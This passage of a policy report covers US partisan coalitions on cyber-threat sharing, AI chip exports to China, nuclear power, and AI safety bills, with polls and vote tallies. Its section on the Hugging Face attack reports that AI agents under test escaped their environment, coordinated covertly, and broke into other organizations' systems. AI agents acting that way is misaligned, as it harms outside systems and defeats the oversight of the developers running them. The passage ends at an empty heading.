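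The lapses seem to have done limited damage. CNAS reports that a security official for a network of health organizations noticed that companies had become less willing to share information with the government, and that some companies involved lawyers sooner. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change," though uncertainty may have kept new organizations from joining. Companies had good reason to expect a renewal, so their behavior during a short lapse doesn't show what they would do if the law ended for good.

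The House version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the law through 2035. That could let the extension bypass Paul's committee, although negotiators usually consult the committees responsible for a subject before adding a provision on it.

The defense bill has divided the parties this year. The House passed its version by only 216–212, according to Riley in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version in July, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill could still pass. In 2023 the House passed its first version of that year's bill 219–210 and the final compromise 310–118.

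### Chip sales to China

Developers train and run AI models on specialized chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The Commerce Department decides which chips companies may export, and to whom, without approval from Congress. Supporters of strict limits argue that China could use the chips to strengthen its military and overtake American AI developers.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Days earlier, six senators from both parties had introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have blocked such sales for at least 30 months, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reported.

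Congress dropped from that year's defense bill a measure that would have given American chip buyers priority. Most Republicans said little about the H200 decision, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. But in March 2026 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged the Commerce Department to pause or reconsider Nvidia's export licenses for China and parts of Southeast Asia.

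Four bills were prominent by the autumn. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* summarizes them:

| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress a larger role in reviewing chip exports | Chip designers and the administration |
| Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to track advanced chips and report suspected diversion | Chip designers |
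| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools for China | Toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' rental of chips in other countries | Overseas data centers |

A revised AI OVERWATCH Act would go further and permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

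### The Nvidia affair

On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips. China denies the allegation about her, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* noted on November 11 that no finding had established that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

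He acknowledged an affair with her on November 8 and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him by November 23, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors.

Republicans then helped expose their own administration's decisions. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, so the records are evidence of a permissive policy, not of what China received. A later summary from his committee said that Nvidia had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the government's proposed sales conditions, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

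At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it expected to divert them. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, told him he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew," according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Warren also asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk.

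The parties agree more on the hazard than on who is to blame. Republicans at the hearings mostly criticized Nvidia, while Democrats also criticized Trump. Democrats have promised to investigate both Nvidia and Trump when they take control of Congress in January. By Frances Lee's reasoning, an investigation centered on the president would give Republicans more reason to defend him.

The affair also weakened the main organized opponent of the bills. Nvidia had long resisted tighter controls but now signaled that it might support some limits. Its revenue from Chinese data centers was already close to zero in August, so a ban on direct sales would cost it little. Limits on shipments to Southeast Asia could cost it more, and in July the company said that a proposal to impose them could have "a material impact on our business."

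### The defense bill in early December

Lawmakers circulated text from several of the chip bills for inclusion in the final defense bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions, and the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, called new limits very likely. Johnson and Thune had reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had as much as a 65% chance of passing. He expected a deal in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over the technology. Some conservatives wanted no chip limits in the bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for leaving them out to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

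### Racing and caution

Treating AI as a contest with China can discourage caution at home, because opponents can argue that any rule that slows American developers helps China. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, defended the SAFE Chips Act by saying that the United States "leads the AI race with communist China." The chip bills restrict where companies may sell chips, but they don't require developers to make their models safer. Separate AI safety bills aim to do that.

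The same approach can make agreements with China harder. A president might offer to relax chip controls in return for Chinese limits on dangerous AI, but couldn't promise to lift a ban that only Congress can repeal. Opponents at home can also attack any concession. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure him, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

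Supporters of controls can reply that if Chinese developers have fewer chips, American companies could use their lead to spend longer on testing without falling behind. Tracking chips might also help each government check that the other was keeping an agreement. Rivals can reach such agreements. Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, and the Senate approved it 93–5.

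This reply is plausible, but it depends on how long the United States keeps its lead and whether it uses that lead for safety, which none of the four bills requires. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. If he is right, controls would preserve the American lead for less time than their supporters expect, and American tracking rules would cover a shrinking share of the chips China uses.

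## Nuclear power: how a partisan split narrowed

The parties moved closer together on nuclear power, unlike on pollution trading, which Republicans stopped supporting after 1990, or cybersecurity, which became a party dispute once it touched on Americans' speech. For decades Republicans were nuclear power's main defenders and many Democrats wanted less of it, but in 2024 all but two of the senators who voted backed a law to make reactors easier to license. Because the law promotes nuclear power, the vote doesn't show that the parties agree about how dangerous it is.

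### Before and after Three Mile Island

A nuclear plant generates electricity using heat from splitting uranium atoms, and some of its waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with no apparent harm to anyone's health. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviewed more than 40 polls taken after the accident. In the Harris polls, supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points before the accident, 1 point just after it, and 12 points in January 1980. Some of the shift came before the accident, and in October 1978 people opposed a plant in their own community by 56% to 35%.

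The House was less willing to restrict nuclear power than its Speaker expected. In May 1979 a House committee approved a six-month ban on construction permits, proposed by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. The newspaper report *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants* quoted Speaker Thomas O'Neill as saying he would be "very surprised" if the ban didn't pass. The House rejected it 135–254 that November. President Carter, also a Democrat, opposed the ban, which would have affected at most eight plants, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979). Republicans held fewer than 160 seats, so at least 95 Democrats must have voted no.

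Just before that vote, the House voted 217–161 to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, report which reactors met which safety rules (League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1979)). At least 82 members who supported the report did not vote for the ban. They evidently accepted that there was a safety problem but did not agree that construction should stop.

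Activists were more united on nuclear power than politicians. *Nuclear Power*, by Cohen and Lichter, reports their October 1980 survey of people who influenced nuclear policy. All 12 activist leaders who replied wanted to halt nuclear development, while about four in five respondents from Congress supported development. Only 27% of the congressional group replied, and supporters of nuclear power may have been more willing to do so.

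The antinuclear movement found most of its allies among Democrats. The party's 1980 platform promised to retire nuclear plants as alternatives became available. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, counted votes against nuclear power as pro-environment in its published ratings of members of Congress, so a Democrat who wanted a good rating had a reason to vote that way. Karol (2018) used those ratings in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* to show that party membership had become steadily more important in environmental voting since the late 1970s.

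But Congress did not split entirely along party lines. In 1981 the Senate voted 69–25 against Edward Kennedy's attempt to cut nuclear research, and many Democrats voted against the cut. The Democratic platform then contained nothing favorable about nuclear energy until 2020, according to an article by the journalist Robert Bryce, summarized in the American Nuclear Society's *After decades, Democrats' platform endorses nuclear energy* (2020).

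### Rising support and the party gap

Whether the gap between the parties' voters has narrowed depends on the survey question. Gallup has asked since 1994 whether people favor "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity." Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* (2023) and *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) give the results by party.

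Gallup also asks whether nuclear power should get "more emphasis, less emphasis, or about the same emphasis" compared with today. *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%* (Riffkin, 2015) reports an early result, and Gallup (2026) reports the latest. In the 2026 survey, Gallup also repeated a question about building a plant "in your area." Gallup (2005) had reported answers to that question by party.

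Pew Research Center asks whether people favor or oppose "more nuclear power plants to generate electricity" (*Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*, 2025). It also asks whether the federal government should encourage nuclear power (*Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues*, 2026).

| Question | Year | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
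| Use of nuclear energy (Gallup) | 2009 | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| | 2023 | 46% | 62% | 16 points |
| | 2025 | 46% | 74% | 28 points |
| More emphasis (Gallup) | 2015 | 24% | 47% | 23 points |
| | 2026 | 41% | 50% | 9 points |
| A plant in your area (Gallup) | 2005 | 27% | 46% | 19 points |
| | 2026 | 41% | 56% | 15 points |
| More nuclear plants (Pew) | 2020 | 37% | 53% | 16 points |
| | 2025 | 52% | 69% | 17 points |
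| Federal encouragement (Pew) | 2022 | 32% | 42% | 10 points |
| | 2026 | 38% | 54% | 16 points |

Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while these Gallup figures leave them out.

The partisan gap narrowed substantially only on the question about emphasis. Support for new plants rose by about 15 points in each party, so the gap there stayed the same, but most Democrats now agreed with most Republicans.

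A Gallup poll of 1,000 people includes only about 300 from each party, so chance can move its party gap by around 10 points. The increase in the gap on the use of nuclear energy, from 16 to 28 points, may therefore mean little. Pew's 2025 survey, with 5,085 people, is more reliable.

Nuclear power also looks bipartisan because the parties have moved so far apart on other energy sources. In 2026 they were 59 points apart on giving more emphasis to wind power, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Opinion on nuclear power divides more by sex than by party. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% of men and 44% of women wanted more nuclear plants.

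### Agreement in Congress and the states

The parties came together more clearly in Congress. The Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act of 2018, which helps companies test new reactor designs with the Department of Energy, passed without a recorded vote. That December Congress also passed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which required the NRC to write licensing rules suited to new kinds of reactor. The NRC finished them in March 2026.

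The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Congress attached the act to a bill on grants for fire departments, so an earlier House vote on a separate nuclear bill is a better measure of support.

| Vote | Tally | Party gap | Bipartisan vote? |
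|---|---|---|---|
| Modernization act, House, December 2018 | 361–10 | At most about 6 points | Yes |
| Separate nuclear bill, House, February 2024 | 365–36 | At most about 19 points | Yes |
| ADVANCE Act, House, May 2024 | 393–13 | At most about 7 points | Yes |
| ADVANCE Act, Senate, June 2024 | 88–2 | About 4 points | Yes |

Two party-line laws are better evidence of agreement than these lopsided votes, because each party supported nuclear power without needing the other's votes. Democrats used the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to create a tax credit for existing reactors. When Republicans cut back that law's support for wind and solar power in July 2025, they preserved many of the tax incentives for nuclear power.

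States moved less evenly, and Salon (2023) reported that Republican-controlled states had adopted more policies in favor of nuclear power. Republican legislatures in Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed limits on new plants between 2016 and 2022. But Democrats in Illinois, which has more reactors than any other state, allowed small new reactors in 2023 and large ones in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, also a Democrat, has backed new plants and discussed them with President Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025).

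In May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. They set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050 and required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

### Why support grew

Climate change gave Democratic leaders a reason to reconsider nuclear power. Their 2020 platform endorsed it as one of several "zero-carbon technologies," and President Biden made it part of his plan for clean electricity. In 2025, 40% of supporters of new plants gave clean or low-carbon energy as their main reason, the most common answer (Pew Research Center, 2025).

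Climate change explains the leaders' change of position better than it explains the voters'. Gallup's *Americans Divided on Nuclear Energy* (2022) found that people who worried a great deal about climate change opposed nuclear energy by 62% to 34%. Democratic support rose from 39% that year to 46% in 2023, which Gallup thought might reflect Biden's efforts.

Biden's endorsement of nuclear power doesn't seem to have put Republicans off, although Democratic messages on climate science did. Republican support was 60% in 2022 and 62% in 2023. Republicans had long heard their own leaders praise nuclear power, so Biden's message gave them no new reason to oppose it. There is also no sign that Trump's orders drove Democrats away. The share of Democrats who want the federal government to encourage nuclear power has changed little since 2023.

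Energy security and industry gave Republicans reasons to keep supporting nuclear power. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Nuclear Energy Gains Popularity* argues that factories will need it. Oil generates very little American electricity, and recent polls fit poorly with Gallup's suggestion that public support for nuclear energy follows oil prices. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who worried a great deal about the supply and cost of energy fell from 47% to 35%, while support for nuclear energy rose from 51% to 61%.

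Nuclear plants and their jobs are spread across areas that both parties represent. Of the 94 operating reactors, 48 are in the South, 22 in the Midwest, 18 in the Northeast and six in the West. This spread probably matters to members of Congress, but only 1% of supporters in Pew's survey mentioned jobs. Comparing the votes of members with and without a plant nearby would test whether plants influence them, but recent votes were too lopsided to reveal much.

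Data centers, which many communities oppose, have created demand for nuclear power from powerful companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have pledged to help expand nuclear power, and technology companies want to revive closed plants, including one at Three Mile Island. This demand came too late to be the main cause of the rise in public support. In Pew's surveys, support for new plants grew from 43% in 2020 to 57% in 2023, but only to 59% by 2025. The companies may matter more in Congress, where they are another organized group for both parties to please.

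### Agreeing for different reasons

A Democrat who wants to replace coal and a Republican who wants to power a factory can support the same reactor without agreeing about climate change. For a law to pass, each party only has to prefer it to having no law.

Opponents of nuclear spending once formed the same kind of alliance. Carter wanted to cancel the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee, which would have produced more plutonium fuel than it used. In 1979, the House voted to keep the project. As its cost rose, fiscal conservatives joined environmentalists who feared the spread of plutonium in opposing it, and Congress stopped funding it in 1983.

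An alliance like this can survive when one side's argument no longer persuades the other, but it can break if either side finds a better way to get what it wants. Democrats might lose interest in nuclear power if batteries and solar power could cut emissions more cheaply, and Republicans might if natural gas stayed cheap. The parties also agree only on measures that serve both their goals. A carbon tax would help reactors compete with gas, but it offers little to a Republican who wants cheap power for industry.

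A survey question can create the same kind of agreement. In ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025), 77% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported converting retired coal plants to nuclear power "if they could provide cleaner and more reliable energy." That wording gives people who worry about pollution and people who worry about power cuts different reasons to agree, and it assumes that the conversion would deliver both benefits.

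### What still divides the parties

Trump's orders turned the NRC's independence into a party issue. In 1974 Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC, and Democrats in Congress protested. Supporters of Trump's approach argue that slow, expensive licensing has kept useful reactors from being built. Critics answer that a commissioner who can be fired for displeasing the president may approve a reactor too soon.

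One order also told the NRC to reconsider how it estimates the harm from radiation. The agency assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. With a common estimate of 5% per sievert, a unit of radiation dose,

**extra cancer deaths = people exposed × dose per person × 0.05**

If a million people each received 0.0001 sieverts, the formula would predict 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 5 deaths. If such small doses were harmless, there would be none. Critics of the formula say it makes companies spend heavily to prevent harm that nobody has observed. Its defenders reply that nobody could detect five extra deaths in a population where cancer will kill many thousands anyway. The dispute is mainly scientific, but a president has now taken a side, which may lead voters to follow their party on it.

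Waste divides Democrats more than it divides the parties. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for storing used fuel, and politicians of both parties in the state have fought the plan. In May 2018 the House voted 340–72 for a bill to revive it. ProPublica's *House Vote 179* lists 119 Democrats in favor and 67 against, while Republicans split 221–5. The party gap was

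**100 × | 119/186 − 221/226 | ≈ 34 points**

The Senate never voted on the bill.

Subsidies raise an older disagreement over the size of government. An Energy Department official once told Bryce that "Democrats are pro-government and antinuclear" while Republicans were the reverse. Most Democrats in Congress are no longer antinuclear. Republicans have accepted tax credits for reactors, but those who want a smaller government still have reason to object as the cost grows.

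### Whether concern about the danger faded

Party leaders agreed to build nuclear plants while their voters still disagreed about safety. In Gallup (2019), 69% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said nuclear plants were safe. That 36-point gap was wider than the 23-point gap on using nuclear energy, so some Democrats supported plants they did not consider safe.

Safety concerns now keep fewer people from supporting new plants. Opposition fell from 55% in 2020 to 39% in 2025. That year, 44% of opponents, or about 17% of all adults, gave safety as their main reason.

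Only a small group in Congress still calls for caution. The two senators who voted against the ADVANCE Act were Markey, who had proposed the 1979 construction ban, and Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats. Most other members have little to gain by warning about the danger while companies, unions and many climate campaigners want more reactors. But concern may also have faded for a good reason, as no commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since 1979.

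Another accident would not necessarily end the agreement. Gallup found 57% support for nuclear power both just before the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan and a year later. An accident at an American plant could have a larger effect, especially on people asked to live near a new plant. In 2026, 57% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans still opposed building a nuclear plant in their own area.

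## Cross-party coalitions on AI bills since 2023

Democrats and Republicans could agree on nuclear power because each party had its own reason to want more of it. Most members of both parties also want American AI companies to succeed, but since 2023 some have formed coalitions to restrain those companies. By early December 2026 the coalitions had produced one prominent law, which covers intimate images published without consent. Congress had set no general safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The largest obstacle has been a dispute over preempting state laws.

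### The first coalitions

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. That autumn they held nine private forums with technology executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. Schumer said all the guests at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, but the question was easy to agree on because it didn't mention any particular rule.

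The group's May 2024 roadmap recommended spending $32 billion a year on nondefense AI research and left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees. The two Republicans mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, while Schumer also wanted safeguards. Research funding fit all of their goals, but no major AI law followed.

In September 2023, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed binding rules that would require developers of advanced models to get a license from a new agency and let people harmed by AI sue. Hawley distrusts large technology companies, and Blumenthal has spent much of his career on consumer protection, so they supported the same rules for different reasons. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass their bill denying AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields platforms from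 many lawsuits. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it with a single objection.

The two senators later went further with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before releasing it. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, warns that the department could end up nationalizing the technology. The senators' partnership has lasted more than three years, but it is weak evidence about either party's views, because two senators can sponsor a bill that few colleagues would vote for.

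House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries created an AI task force in February 2024 with 12 members from each party. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, chaired it. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations but did not settle whether Congress should override state laws. In April 2026 Obernolte and Lieu combined more than 20 earlier proposals into one bill. By late November no committee had taken it up for amendments and a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

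### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had more success with a narrower bill. Their TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

The Senate passed the bill in February 2025 without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409–2 in April. Both no votes came from Republicans, so the party gap was about 1 point. President Trump signed it in May. Democrats didn't turn against the bill when First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, though Frances Lee's work on presidential bills might suggest they would.

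The victims were easy to identify, and many were teenage girls whose classmates had made the images. Several large platforms supported the bill. Digital rights groups objected that the 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to remove lawful images too, but they couldn't give either party much reason to vote no. The law imposes duties on platforms and on people who publish the images, but none on the companies that train AI models.

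A related bill from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let victims sue the people who make sexual fakes. The Senate passed it in January 2026, again without a recorded vote. Reason notes that this bill doesn't make AI companies liable either.

### The 99–1 vote

Technology companies want one set of national rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

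Opponents of preemption argue that Congress has passed few AI rules, so canceling state laws would leave companies with hardly any. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill used budget reconciliation, so Senate Republicans could have passed the ban without Democratic votes.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared the ban would cancel state protections for children and musicians. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban altogether. On July 1 the Senate agreed by 99–1. The only no vote came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, which makes the party gap

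**100 × | 47/47 − 52/53 | ≈ 2 points**

with the two independents counted as Democrats.

The tally makes Republicans look more opposed to preemption than they were. Cruz had led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate, but he voted to remove it once he was going to lose. Four months later, Republicans in Congress were circulating preemption language again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but the final text did not include it.

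### The executive order

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, pointed out that a president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order could only threaten states with lawsuits and lost money.

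These threats may have had some effect in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement. Butler's group said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado's leaders had doubts about the original law before the lawsuits, so pressure from Washington can't be the only reason they weakened it.

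In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws and impose few new duties. Some Republicans outside Washington opposed the request.

### Votes in the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers. California's September 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Democrats hold large majorities in all three legislatures, including three-quarters of the seats in California, so they could have passed these laws without Republican votes.

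New York's vote is more informative than the others because so few members opposed the bill. In June 2025 its safety bill, the RAISE Act, passed the state Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats and 103 of the 150 Assembly seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted yes. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law before she signed it.

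The sharpest fight in California was among Democrats. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did.

In Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, the White House opposed a Republican's AI bill. State representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and giving whistleblowers the right to sue. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the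 bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill died in the state Senate.

Fiefia then defeated a sitting Republican senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Many things besides AI affect primaries, but his quarrel with the White House evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters. He plans to reintroduce the bill next session.

These votes suggest that state Republicans will often support transparency and incident reporting if their national leaders stay out of the debate. But one committee in Utah and one legislature in New York are a small sample, and neither vote shows what Republicans would do if companies and the White House both lobbied them hard.

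### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would require large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The audits and the limit on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

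The draft offered companies preemption of state laws in return for accepting new duties. On acid rain, Congress could give a utility more free allowances without increasing pollution. Preemption, by contrast, would have helped companies but hurt states and people who valued their laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also have replaced the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, although lawyers thought its main duties drew on them.

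Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, recorded that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions, criticized the preemption. Three House members from each party backed the draft. But Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, also wrote against the three-year freeze.

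Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said 50 different state laws would make the United States fall behind China. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, even in a bill that overrode state laws. A Republican could object to the draft because it limited states or because it regulated companies.

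The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The bills on research, standards and similar subjects cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety provisions became a separate bill.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human direction, when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to an independent review, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI didn't know about the attack for about a week. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had left test environments and entered other organizations'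 systems.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. Two days later, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions from their June draft as the FRONTIER Act. Most of the FRONTIER Act's ideas were already public in June, so it wasn't a response to the attack.

Other proposals responded more directly to the attack. In September, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Their bill would direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also proposed letting victims sue when an AI agent hacks them.

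On September 15, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to pass AI safeguards quickly. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) names Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu among them, even though Lieu had rejected the June draft. The next day, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on safeguards. Johnson had already said Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, and he sent members home a day early.

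Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" on September 14. This party cue was about the hazard itself and could damage cross-party agreement more than his opposition to particular rules. Three Republicans still signed the letter the next day, but they had worked on AI bills or with Democrats before.

So far the attack has led to bills, letters and investigations, but no new law. That isn't unusually slow, since Congress took about ten months after the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack to require companies to report cyberattacks.

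### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with duties that increase with the size of the company. These duties include publishing information about each model, writing a plan to manage severe risks, reporting serious incidents and paying for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would also need ongoing assessments by government-licensed organizations.

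The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Under one of its definitions, developers would have to reduce such risks until a model's expected benefits outweighed them. Reagan's economists applied a similar test to ozone depletion, using estimates of skin cancer deaths. Nobody has comparably firm estimates for an AI catastrophe, so much would depend on the assessors' judgment.

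If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," the commerce secretary could order the company to suspend or restrict it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost the company up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

As introduced, the bill would also bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate people who use AI.

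### Trahan's new version

On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could keep a three-day deadline, but the federal deadline would override a 30-day one. The original bill would prevent states from imposing either deadline as a new duty. Some laws would be harder to compare. A state might require faster reports but fewer audits, and someone would have to decide whether its law was stronger overall.

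Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also make developers disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's party, the Democrats, will control the House in January, so she will depend less on Republican votes there. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill.

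The new version would probably please Lieu, who accepts federal preemption in principle but opposes a bill that stops states from going further. It gives companies less, because a business that operates nationally would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. The bill could therefore lose its Republican author over the preemption clause, even though he and Trahan agreed on audits, incident reports and emergency orders.

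### Other bills of 2026

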